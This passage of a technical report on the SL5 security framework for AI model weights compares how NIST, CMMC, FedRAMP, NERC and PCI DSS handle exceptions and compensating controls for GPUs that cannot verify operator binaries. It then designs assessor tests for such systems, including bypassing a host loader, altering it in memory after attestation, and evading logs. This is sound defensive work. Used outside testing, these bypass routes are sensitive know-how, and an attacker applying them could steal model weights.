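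Part 1.6 of CIP-010-4 applies to changes to operating systems, firmware, commercial or open-source applications, and security patches. Before such a change, a utility must verify who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it, but only "when the method to do so is available" from the software's source. If a supplier publishes neither signatures nor hashes, the utility can install the software without the check, and it doesn't need permission or a substitute measure. As evidence, it can show a change record or a description of an automatic verification process, which it must keep for three years. The exemption has no end date, but at every change the utility must consider again whether a verification method is available.

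Other parts of CIP-010-4 apply "where technically feasible". A utility that can't meet one of those parts has to apply for a formal exception and take compensating or mitigating measures. The standard is therefore more lenient about a missing supplier signature than about some other technical obstacles.

CMMC, the US Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, has a broader exemption called an "enduring exception". The scheme is part of federal regulations, published in full in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) describes an enduring exception as a special circumstance or system where full compliance is not feasible. A glossary by Ancitus lists medical devices, test equipment and industrial control technology among the examples. The contractor records the exception and its mitigations in its system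 security plan, the document that describes how it meets each requirement. The assessor then marks the requirement as "MET", and the contractor doesn't need a plan to fix the problem.

The advice contractors receive is stricter than the regulation. GuidePoint Security's *Understanding CMMC* describes an enduring exception as a hardware or firmware limitation that requires a compensating control and periodic review. The regulation requires the contractor only to describe the exception "along with any mitigations", and sets no standard for how effective those mitigations must be.

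A GPU that can't verify operator binaries would fit GuidePoint Security's description almost perfectly. It is less clear whether it would fit the regulation, because a GPU in an ordinary data centre doesn't resemble the regulation's examples. An assessor might also object that the contractor chose to buy the GPUs, whereas a hospital may have no alternative to a particular medical device.

A contractor might not need the exception. CMMC's highest level requires contractors to verify critical software "using root of trust mechanisms or cryptographic signatures", but doesn't require the accelerator to perform the check. Verifying the vendor's signature on a software package before installation could be enough.

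An accelerator that verifies only its firmware would pass under an exemption of this type. The NERC wording would still require the company to check a signed package of vendor libraries, but not the operator binaries that a compiler generates later, because nobody outside the company supplies them. Custom software is also a separate category in CIP-010-4, and Part 1.6 does not cover it.

In SL5, a clause limited to chips "that support it" would, as far as is known, exempt every NVIDIA data-centre GPU from the new part of SI-7(15).

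A standard can also allow for missing hardware functions without an exemption, by recommending a measure instead of requiring it. Help Net Security writes that ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms prohibits remote access to root accounts, but that shared accelerators "should" isolate users from each other. In ETSI's documents, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. If the specification itself uses "should" for isolation, a platform whose accelerators cannot isolate users needs no exemption from that provision.

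### Equivalent protection

NIST's general rule is in *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53B, the companion to its catalogue of controls. An organisation starts from a baseline and tailors it to its own systems. It can replace a control with a compensating one on three conditions:

1. It looks for the substitute in NIST's catalogue first, and elsewhere only if the catalogue has nothing suitable.
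2. It explains why it can't implement the original control and how the substitute provides equivalent protection.
3. It assesses the remaining risk and accepts it.

The organisation records its reasons for using the substitute in the security plan. In a US federal agency, a senior "authorising official" decides whether the system may operate and takes formal responsibility for the risk. The substitute is normally allowed for as long as that authorisation lasts, which is either until a set end date or indefinitely under regular monitoring. NIST sets no maximum duration and no numerical test of equivalence.

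One can reasonably argue that NIST's rule on compensating controls already applies to SL5 unless SL5 excludes it. SL5 is an overlay on NIST's controls, and its full version will build on Defense Department rules, under which tailoring is also normal. The *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, a risk management guide from the department's chief information officer, tells owners of AI systems to adapt their security measures throughout a system's life, from acquisition to disposal.

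But a private AI company has no authorising official. SL5 solves a similar problem for secure buildings by letting the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit them. Thiergart lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The same doubt would apply if the officer accepted a missing signature check. The officer might have to make that decision shortly before a planned training run, and the consequences could extend far beyond the company.

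The draft reproduces one NIST passage that points towards substitutes. Under SA-20, an organisation may decide that it can't trust a critical component and should build its own. If it has no other supplier and chooses not to build one, NIST suggests additional controls, including more auditing and tighter restrictions on system tools. An AI company that can't buy a suitable GPU or design its own is in a similar position. But the passage concerns components that an organisation distrusts, and it does not treat extra auditing as equivalent to a trustworthy component.

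FedRAMP accepts a substitute for a control after an independent assessor tests it and a government agency accepts the risk. Its long-standing template for security plans lets a cloud provider mark the control as having an "alternative implementation" and describe the substitute. The approval lasts as long as the authorisation, subject to continuous monitoring. FedRAMP now sorts its controls into lettered classes, so a provider should check whether the template still applies.

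### The PCI DSS tests

The most explicit tests come from PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. A company can use a compensating control if a legitimate technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. In version 4.0.1 (2024), the substitute has to pass five tests:

1. It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
2. It provides a similar level of defence.
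3. It goes "above and beyond" the other requirements of the standard.
4. It addresses any additional risk that results from not meeting the original requirement.
5. It works now and in the future, so it can't excuse a task that the company missed in the past.

The company fills in a worksheet that covers the constraint, the purpose of the original requirement, the remaining risk, the substitute, and how the company tested and will maintain it. An assessor reviews all this at each annual assessment, so the company can use the substitute for years but has to justify it each time.

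These tests would be useful for SL5 because they exclude weak substitutes. SI-7(15) is meant to keep unauthorised code off an accelerator even when an attacker controls the host. A loader on an ordinary host stops some intruders, but it fails the second test because an attacker who controls the host can switch it off.

The third test rules out more substitutes. SL5 already requires signed software and an allowlist in Weight Enclaves under CM-7(5), two-person approval under AC-3(2), network isolation under SC-7(21), and the bandwidth cap under SC-7(10). A company can't offer any of these as its substitute for SI-7(15), because it would have to implement them even if its accelerators checked every signature. PCI DSS lets a company count an existing requirement that applies to a different area, but these four controls all apply to Weight Enclaves or to the work inside them.

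Of the more ambitious options, the best candidate on current hardware is a loader in a CPU enclave, paired with an accelerator that natively supports confidential computing. This setup relies on the CPU's isolation, so whether the protection is "similar" depends on how likely the assessor thinks an attacker is to break that isolation. The enclave is probably good enough against an ordinary criminal group, but it is much harder to justify when the attacker is the state operation that SL5 assumes.

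The fourth test would require the company to address this weakness. For example, it could refuse to release the decryption key for the weights to an enclave with outdated CPU firmware, and keep physical attackers away from the server. The fifth would require a plan for new drivers, new GPU models and newly discovered CPU flaws.

The company would also need a separate answer to composition attacks, which no substitute for the signature check provides by itself.

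### Equivalence for a whole facility

A company might argue that its facility as a whole is secure enough, even if one control is missing. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly supports this argument. It proposes purpose-built facilities at Security Level 5 for running trained models, and claims that companies can implement them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes (devices that let data flow only one way), and relies on mathematical proofs that the most critical components behave correctly.

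If RAND is right, companies can protect some models against states without waiting for new accelerators. But the facilities are for inference, with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so they don't help researchers who train models or change their code every day. RAND also recommends that interested organisations start detailed design and prototyping, so its claim that such facilities are possible now is a judgement about an architecture, without results from a completed data centre.

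NIST's rule and the one in PCI DSS both compare a substitute with one particular control, so neither is well suited to this argument. A company would have to show how the facility prevents each attack that SI-7(15) should prevent, including one in which a malicious binary changes a model's answers without sending any data out. A data diode wouldn't stop that attack, but fixed, signed software might.

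### Limited time to fix the problem

Some regimes let an organisation operate with a known deficiency while it works on a fix. A FedRAMP provider keeps a plan of action and milestones, which lists each weakness, the person responsible for fixing it and the date the fix is due. The traditional deadlines are 30 days for high-risk weaknesses, 90 for moderate and 180 for low. If the fix has to come from a supplier, the provider must contact the supplier at least monthly and report on progress. For a high-risk weakness, it must also reduce the risk by other means while it waits.

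CMMC has two routes that are easy to confuse. The first is for a "temporary deficiency", which eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* defines as one that the contractor can correct and that has a known fix available or in progress. A typical case is a validated encryption product that needs a security patch when the patched version has not been validated yet. If the contractor properly records the deficiency in an operational plan of action and reviews its progress, the assessor marks the requirement as met. The regulation sets no standard duration for a temporary deficiency.

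A temporary deficiency normally arises after the contractor has implemented the requirement. The definition makes a narrow exception for problems with a small part of the equipment during the first roll-out, but it doesn't cover a function that none of the equipment has ever had.

The other route is conditional certification, for a contractor that fails some requirements at its assessment. At Level 2, the middle level, the assessor starts from 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each unmet requirement:

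*score = 110 − points for unmet requirements*

The contractor needs at least 88 points, or 80%, and with few exceptions it can postpone only one-point requirements. It then has 180 days to meet the postponed requirements. *Definitions*, a section of the US defence procurement rules, treats a conditional Level 2 status as current for no more than 180 days. GuidePoint Security puts temporary deficiencies in the same kind of plan as postponed requirements, but the regulation uses a separate document for each, and the 180-day limit applies only to postponed requirements.

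An accelerator that doesn't verify operator binaries would fit neither route well. No fix is known to be available or in progress, so the gap is not a temporary deficiency. Conditional certification allows only 180 days, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that new security hardware would take one to four years. CMMC's scoring would probably prevent postponement anyway, because it assigns five points to requirements whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of protected information, and theft is the main danger of running unauthorised code next to model weights.

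A firmware update would be much quicker than a new chip. BlueField-3 gained its signature check through a firmware update, so some existing GPUs might too, although it isn't known whether firmware alone could keep out code disguised as data. If NVIDIA announced such an update, a company could credibly ask for time to install it.

SL5 could set a longer period that suits chip development. For example, the exception could end 12 months after the first suitable accelerator goes on sale or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Without the fixed date, the exception would last indefinitely if no vendor built the function.

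### No exception

Even regimes that usually accept substitutes may refuse them for a few requirements. FedRAMP's traditional template for readiness assessments lists several federal mandates, including validated cryptography wherever a system needs encryption. The assessor may answer "yes" only if the provider fully meets the mandate, and must answer "no" for an alternative implementation. The provider therefore can't pass until it meets the mandate.

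Strictness is reasonable there because a provider that lacks a validated encryption product can buy one of the many on the market. SI-7(15), taken literally, is equally strict about a function that the company may not be able to buy.

Under this type of rule, a company whose accelerators verify only firmware can't claim SL5 for a Weight Enclave that contains them. It could design its own accelerator, as a few of the largest companies do, or wait for a vendor to offer one with the missing function. In the meantime, it could aim for a lower level, such as Security Level 3, since RAND designed its framework to be implemented step by step. The company could still install a loader in an enclave, but it couldn't describe the result as SL5.

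The table compares the rules for an accelerator that verifies its firmware but not operator binaries. "Operator binaries exempt" means the company could comply without checking those binaries anywhere.

| Type | Rule | Evidence required | Duration | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt if incapable | CNSSI 1253 wording, if SL5 applied it to SI-7(15) | That the component lacks the function | As long as it lacks it | Operator binaries exempt |
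| Exempt if incapable | NERC CIP-010-4, Part 1.6 | Record of the checks that were possible | Until the next change, when the question arises again | Vendor packages checked; generated binaries exempt |
| Exempt if incapable | CMMC enduring exception | Description and any mitigations in the security plan | No limit | Possible pass, if the assessor accepts that compliance isn't feasible |
| Equivalent protection | NIST SP 800-53B | Reasons, proof of equivalence, accepted risk | As long as the authorisation | Depends on the official who accepts the risk |
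| Equivalent protection | FedRAMP alternative implementation | Description and independent assessment | As long as the authorisation | Depends on the agency |
| Equivalent protection | PCI DSS compensating control | Worksheet showing that the substitute passes all five tests | Until the next annual assessment | Host loader fails; enclave loader is arguable |
| Time-limited deficiency | FedRAMP plan of action | Milestones and monthly contact with the supplier | 30, 90 or 180 days, with special treatment if the supplier must provide the fix | Substitute needed while waiting, if the risk is high |
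| Time-limited deficiency | CMMC temporary deficiency | Known fix and progress reviews | No standard limit | Fail, because no fix is known |
| Time-limited deficiency | CMMC conditional Level 2 status | At least 88 points and a plan to fix the rest | 180 days | Fail, if the requirement is worth five points |
| No exception | FedRAMP federal mandates | Full compliance | No limit | Fail, if code authentication were a mandate |
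| No exception | SL5 SI-7(15), read literally | Verification by the accelerator | No limit | Fail |

### The case for exceptions

The strongest reason to allow exceptions is that companies already have weights to protect. Refusing the SL5 label to a company with H100s would leave its models on those GPUs and may remove its reason to follow the rest of the standard. A rule on substitutes would give its security team a target now, and would favour an enclave loader over a simpler check that fails once an attacker controls the host.

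Exceptions also encourage honesty. Without them, a company under pressure to comply has a reason to read its obligations narrowly. It might claim that it meets SI-7(15) because the host verified the vendor's package. To get an official exception, it would instead have to state in writing that its accelerators don't check operator binaries and explain how it addresses this.

Whether a standard accepts substitutes matters more if a voluntary standard becomes a contractual requirement. NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centres is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications have become requirements for government contractors, and expects that this one may too. A company that has signed a contract with a requirement its hardware cannot meet must either break the contract or misrepresent its equipment. Mondaq therefore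 advises companies to ask NIST for "adequate flexibility" while the text is still a draft.

### The case against

Exceptions reduce the pressure on vendors. SA-4 depends on customers insisting on new functions before a chip is designed, and customers who can comply without those functions have less reason to insist. NERC's wording is especially unfortunate because customers have less to check when their supplier offers less. If SL5 copied it, a chip maker could exempt all its customers from SI-7(15) by leaving the function out.

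A label can also hide the exception. When a CMMC assessor marks an enduring exception as "MET", the contractor's final status looks the same as that of a contractor that fully meets the requirement. This may not matter much for an old piece of test equipment. But an SL5 label is a claim about resistance to the world's most capable attackers, and a company's good reason for buying a GPU without the function doesn't make the GPU more resistant. People may rely on that label when they decide whether a dangerous model is safe to train or store.

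Substitutes are also hard to compare. NIST requires equivalent protection, but the organisation that wants the exception writes the argument for it, so two companies could install the same loader and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is equivalent. The PCI DSS tests are better, but an assessor still has to judge what counts as "similar" for a risk that nobody can measure well.

### Separate rules for old and new chips

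The two sides are partly arguing about different purchases. Usability matters most for accelerators a company already owns, while pressure on vendors comes from future orders. SL5 could therefore accept tested substitutes under SI-7(15) for existing chips and keep SA-4 strict for new ones.

This would not be enough on its own, because a company that needs more GPUs next year can't buy them with a function that no vendor offers. SA-4 could accept a contract in which the vendor commits to a delivery date for the function, while the company uses a substitute for the chips it receives before then. The vendor would still have to agree, and a large buyer, or several buyers with the same contract terms, would be more likely to persuade it than a small company acting alone.

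The label should also include the exception, as in "SL5, except that a CPU enclave authenticates operator binaries, until December 2029". This is less attractive than "SL5", but customers and governments can see from it what they are relying on. The awkward wording would also give the company a reason to keep pressing its vendor for the missing hardware function.

SL5 is still open to such changes. In *About*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) invite comments from AI companies, government agencies and data-centre operators, and each control's page in the web edition has a feedback form. A company that wants a substitute recognised could propose exact wording for SI-7(15), including which attacker the substitute must stop and when the exception ends.

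## How would an assessor test a system whose accelerators cannot verify signatures?

If SL5 accepted a substitute for the signature check in SI-7(15), an assessor would have to test whether it works. NIST's method for assessing controls is in SP 800-53A, the companion to its control catalogue. The current edition is Revision 5 (NIST, 2022), which had a patch release in November 2023. The method covers SI-7(15) as NIST wrote it, so SL5's additions about operator binaries, compromised hosts and the order of operations need their own tests.

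### Examining, interviewing and testing

Assessors use three methods, which NIST defines in its machine-readable format for controls. Examining means reviewing documents, mechanisms or activities. Interviewing means talking with people to clarify a point or obtain evidence. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions.

SI-7(15) leaves the organisation to define which components it authenticates before installation. According to ATO Pathways' *SI-7.15*, a copy of NIST's data, the assessor first checks that the organisation has defined them, then determines whether its cryptographic mechanisms authenticate them. A company that lists only GPU firmware and driver packages could pass both steps without anyone mentioning operator binaries, so an assessor should read the list closely.

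On a GPU cluster, the three methods would apply roughly as follows:

- Examine the list of components, the signing policy, the design documents, the trusted keys, the settings of whatever does the checking, and its audit records.
- Interview the people responsible for software integrity, the administrators, and the engineers who compile and sign operator binaries.
- Test the checking mechanism with both signed and unsigned components.

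Interviews can reveal undocumented exceptions. For example, a night-shift administrator may know how to switch the check off when the binary for an unusual matrix shape is missing. The sample questions in myctrl.tools' *SI-7(15) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* are too general to reveal this. They cover who monitors integrity, which logs show that the control is active, and whether the company can produce recent malware reports, but not whether the host or the accelerator checks the signatures.

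NIST describes its assessment procedures as a starting point that assessors can tailor. According to the summary reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, the organisation decides how rigorous the assessment should be, based on its risk assessment. NIST offers step-by-step assessment cases only for Revision 3 of the catalogue, and it won't write any for later revisions because the group behind the cases has disbanded. It suggests using the old cases as a model.

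SI-7(15) requires mechanisms that authenticate code but doesn't specify what should happen to code that fails authentication. Another control in the catalogue, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-14 Signed Components*, requires preventing the installation of components without a verified signature from an approved signer. An assessor can therefore reasonably treat refusal to install such components as the pass condition.

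Spacecraft guidance also provides a precedent for testing code as it loads. SPARTA's *SI-7(15)* applies code authentication to "any load placed in executable memory", including small patches sent to a satellite in orbit. An operator binary would fit that description. Under the guidance, the flight software checks those patches, which supports SL5's requirement to check code at load time but not its requirement that the accelerator do the checking.

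### Testing accelerators before acceptance

SR-5(2), a supply chain control, requires an organisation to assess a component before selecting, accepting or modifying it. In Thiergart's SL5 version, the buyer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid cryptographic proofs, and that "firmware verification rejects unsigned code". According to NIST's discussion of the control, the company's own staff or an outside body can do this work.

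For the firmware test, the buyer needs a genuine image and three bad ones: one without a signature, one signed with the wrong key, and one with a byte changed after signing. The GPU should boot with the genuine image and reject the others, even when the tester has full control of the host. Without the genuine image, a rejection might only mean that the test equipment was faulty.

To test attestation, the buyer sends the GPU a fresh random number and checks that the signed report contains it. The buyer then submits an old report, which the verifying software should reject. To test memory isolation, the buyer has the GPU store a known pattern in protected memory, then tries to read it using a program with administrator rights on the host.

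An accelerator could pass all of this and still run any operator binary. The buyer should also turn off every check on the host and load an unsigned operator binary directly. If the binary runs, the accelerator doesn't meet SI-7(15) under SL5, whatever the vendor claims in its documents. The phrase "unsigned code" is loose enough that a buyer could write this test into the purchase contract and still follow SR-5(2).

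SL5 doesn't set the size of the sample, and the right size depends on the fault. A function that is missing from the design is missing from every GPU of that model and firmware version, so a handful of units would reveal it. Tampering may affect only a few. If an attacker has altered a fraction *f* of a large delivery, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of the altered GPUs is

*(1 − f)ⁿ*

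If one GPU in 100 is altered, the buyer has to test 299 for a 95% chance of including at least one. If one in 1,000 is altered, a sample of 300 would include none 74% of the time. Including an altered GPU in the sample helps only if the test can detect the alteration.

### Checking every device that arrives

To catch tampering, a buyer needs a check that is cheap enough to run on every device. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, describe one that NIST built with manufacturers including Dell, HP, Intel and Seagate. The guide, also known as SP 1800-34, covers laptops and servers. The procedure has five steps:

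1. The manufacturer records the device's attributes, such as its components, in a file that it ties to the device's identity through a hardware root of trust.
2. When the device arrives, the buyer verifies that the file is authentic and comes from the manufacturer.
3. Software compares the recorded attributes with those it finds in the device.
4. If they match, the buyer puts the device into service.
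5. The buyer repeats the comparison periodically while the device is in use.

In the second phase of the project, Diamond and colleagues added a central monitoring system that detects swapped components and changed firmware.

The same procedure would suit accelerators. The manufacturer's file could list each GPU's identity key, firmware versions and memory, and a company that buys 10,000 GPUs could check all of them automatically. But these checks only confirm that each GPU is the one the manufacturer shipped. A genuine GPU would pass them and still run an unsigned operator binary, so the buyer still needs to run the acceptance tests on a sample.

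Some of the guide's tools were proofs of concept that nobody had commercialised by December 2022, and none of the hardware that the manufacturers contributed was an AI accelerator.

### An illustrative cluster

A hypothetical company serves one language model on 1,000 GPUs. The GPUs verify their firmware with the manufacturer's key and sign attestation reports, but they run any operator binary that the driver sends. To compensate, the company runs a loader on each host, and every other program must go through it to use the GPU. The loader checks each binary against a signed allowlist and each launch against an approved plan, and it reports its decisions to a separate log server.

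| Part of the SL5 requirement | What the GPU does | Substitute | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Verifies the manufacturer's signature at start-up | None needed | Acceptance test results; installed firmware versions |
| Operator binaries | Runs whatever the driver sends | The loader checks each hash against the allowlist | The list, its signing records, and the loader's source code and settings |
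| Order of operations | Runs launches as they arrive | The loader checks each launch against the plan | The plan, with an argument that its outputs are safe to release |
| Attestation | Signs a report on its firmware and configuration | Measured boot on the host, covering the loader | Reports, reference values and the verifier's decisions |
| Logs | Keeps no known record of operator binaries | The loader sends each decision to the log server | Log entries, alerts and the server's own access records |

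The tester's rights depend on whether the assessor assumes the host is trusted or compromised. The tester works from an ordinary user account if the host is assumed to be trusted, but gets administrator rights and may change the running operating system if it is assumed to be compromised. NIST's SI-7(15) does not specify an attacker, so a company could assume a trusted host, but SL5 requires the assumption that the host is compromised.

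For each part, the assessor can report one of three results:

- Met by the device: the accelerator enforces the requirement itself.
- Met by a substitute under stated assumptions: something else enforces it, and the report names what has to hold for that to work.
- Not met: the tester got past the check, or there was no check.

If the assessor could only record "met" or "not met", they would have to treat the loader's check as either equivalent to a check on the chip or worthless.

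### Trying to get an unlisted binary past the loader

A good test uses code that is harmless but easy to recognise. FedRAMP reproduces a NIST control for malware scanners, SI-3(6), in which the organisation introduces known benign code and verifies both that the scanner detects it and that the incident is reported.

The assessor could compile a binary that writes the number 1 to a fixed place in GPU memory and have the company add it to the allowlist. A second version writes 2 instead and stays off the list. The loader passes if the first version runs, the second doesn't, the memory still contains 1, the log server has a record of the refusal, and an alert reaches the security team.

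The tester then repeats the attempt in other forms, including PTX that the driver would compile, code that a program builds in memory, a listed binary with one byte changed, and a binary that appeared only on an old version of the list. The tester should also try swapping the file after the loader has checked it, and copying code into GPU memory as data and launching it from there.

Suppose the loader refuses all of these from an ordinary account. With administrator rights, the tester can bypass the loader by directly writing a launch command into the GPU's queue. The second binary runs and the memory contains 2. Neither the GPU nor the binary is different, but the result changes from "met by a substitute" to "not met".

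### Disturbing the order

To test the launch plan, the tester uses only approved binaries. If the plan has *n* launches, the tester can leave out each one, repeat each one, and swap each neighbouring pair, which gives

*n + n + (n − 1) = 3n − 1*

variations. A plan with 300 launches has 899, few enough to test automatically. Some swaps may be legitimate because the two operations don't depend on each other, and the company should identify these beforehand. The tester also changes the memory addresses and matrix sizes. The loader passes if it stops every forbidden variation before any output leaves the GPU.

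These tests show only that the loader follows the plan. To judge whether the plan is safe, the assessor has to examine the company's argument about what the outputs can reveal. If that argument is poor, the result should be "not met" even if the loader stopped all 899 variations.

A tester with administrator rights doesn't need to vary the plan, because the bypass that lets an unlisted binary run also lets approved binaries run in the wrong order.

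### Attestation and logs

The GPU's attestation report covers firmware and configuration but not the loader, so testing the loader depends on the host's measured boot. The tester changes one byte of the loader's file and restarts the machine. A verifier on another server should detect the new hash and withhold the key that decrypts the weights. The tester should also respond to an attestation request meant for one GPU with a report from another, which the verifier should reject.

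With administrator rights, the tester can alter the loader in memory after start-up. The measurements still describe the original file, so the verifier keeps approving a machine whose loader now accepts everything. The company couldn't use these measurements to claim "continuous" attestation of operator binaries.

To test the logs, the tester makes, say, 90 attempts to load listed binaries and ten to load unlisted ones, then checks that the logs show exactly 90 acceptances and ten refusals. Next, the tester edits an old entry to see whether the server detects the change. Finally, the tester disconnects the log server. The loader should then stop accepting binaries, because otherwise an intruder could avoid the log by cutting a cable.

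When the tester bypasses the loader, the log has no entry for the launch, and its chain of hashes stays valid.

### Moving the loader into a confidential VM

The company could run the loader inside a confidential VM and use the GPU's confidential-computing mode. The tester then controls everything on the server except the VM. A launch command written from outside the VM should fail because it lacks a valid authentication tag. A changed loader should produce a different measurement, so the key service should withhold the weights.

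The assessor can also test what happens when the session ends. According to NVIDIA, the session keys are lost if the driver shuts down the GPU's state, and the GPU then does not accept a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. The assessor can write a known pattern to GPU memory, stop the driver, and confirm that a new session fails before the reset and that the pattern is gone afterwards.

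Confidential mode blocks developer tools such as NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, so an assessor can't use the profiler to compare the loader's log with what actually ran. The assessor can still use the binaries that write 1 and 2, because the values they write show which one ran. One of the confidential modes allows only one GPU per VM, so a successful test in that mode doesn't cover a model spread over eight GPUs.

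| Part | Host trusted | Host compromised, ordinary loader | Host compromised, loader in a confidential VM | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Device | Device | Device | A stolen manufacturer's key; flaws in signed firmware |
| Operator binaries | Substitute | Not met | Substitute | Malicious code that somebody approved |
| Order of operations | Substitute | Not met | Substitute, for a fixed workload | An approved plan that leaks |
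| Attestation | Device for firmware; substitute for the loader | Device for firmware; not met for the loader | Device for firmware; substitute for the loader | Changes after the measurement |
| Logs | Substitute | Not met | Substitute | A compromised log server |

The table assumes that the cluster passes every test its design allows it to pass. Each "substitute" in the fourth column also assumes that the CPU isolates the VM and that the software inside has no exploitable flaw. If the tester gets into the VM, the four substitutes fail together, because they all rely on the same loader. The assessor should write these assumptions next to the result, with the driver and firmware versions the tester used. Whether the result counts as compliance depends on the standard's rules about substitutes.

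The assessor should also not average the rows. With an ordinary loader and a compromised host, the cluster fully meets the firmware requirement but fails SI-7(15), because an attacker needs only one unsigned operator binary to copy the weights.

### Evidence that should not be enough

An attestation report that covers only firmware is the document most likely to mislead an assessor. It is cryptographically sound and comes from the accelerator itself, but it would look the same whether the GPU was running the company's model or a program that copied the model's weights. Neither the authentication tag on an encrypted transfer nor a vendor's signature on a library package proves that anyone approved the binaries a compiler generates later.

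Documents and settings are weak evidence too. A screenshot can show that a check is on, but not who can turn it off, which matters for a check like Huawei's on Ascend operators. Where a manual contradicts itself, as NVIDIA's does about BlueField-3, the assessor should rely on a test.

A log with no refusals may mean that nobody has tried to load an unlisted binary, or that the loader accepts everything. An assessor who finds such a log should try to load some unlisted binaries and check that the log records the refusals.

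Test results also go out of date, because a new driver, for example, may open another route to the GPU. SI-6, which FedRAMP lists for its Classes C and D, requires organisations to verify that their security functions work correctly and to alert named staff when a verification test fails. A sensible schedule for this cluster would repeat the binary and bypass tests after every update to the driver, firmware or loader, before the weights return to the machine.
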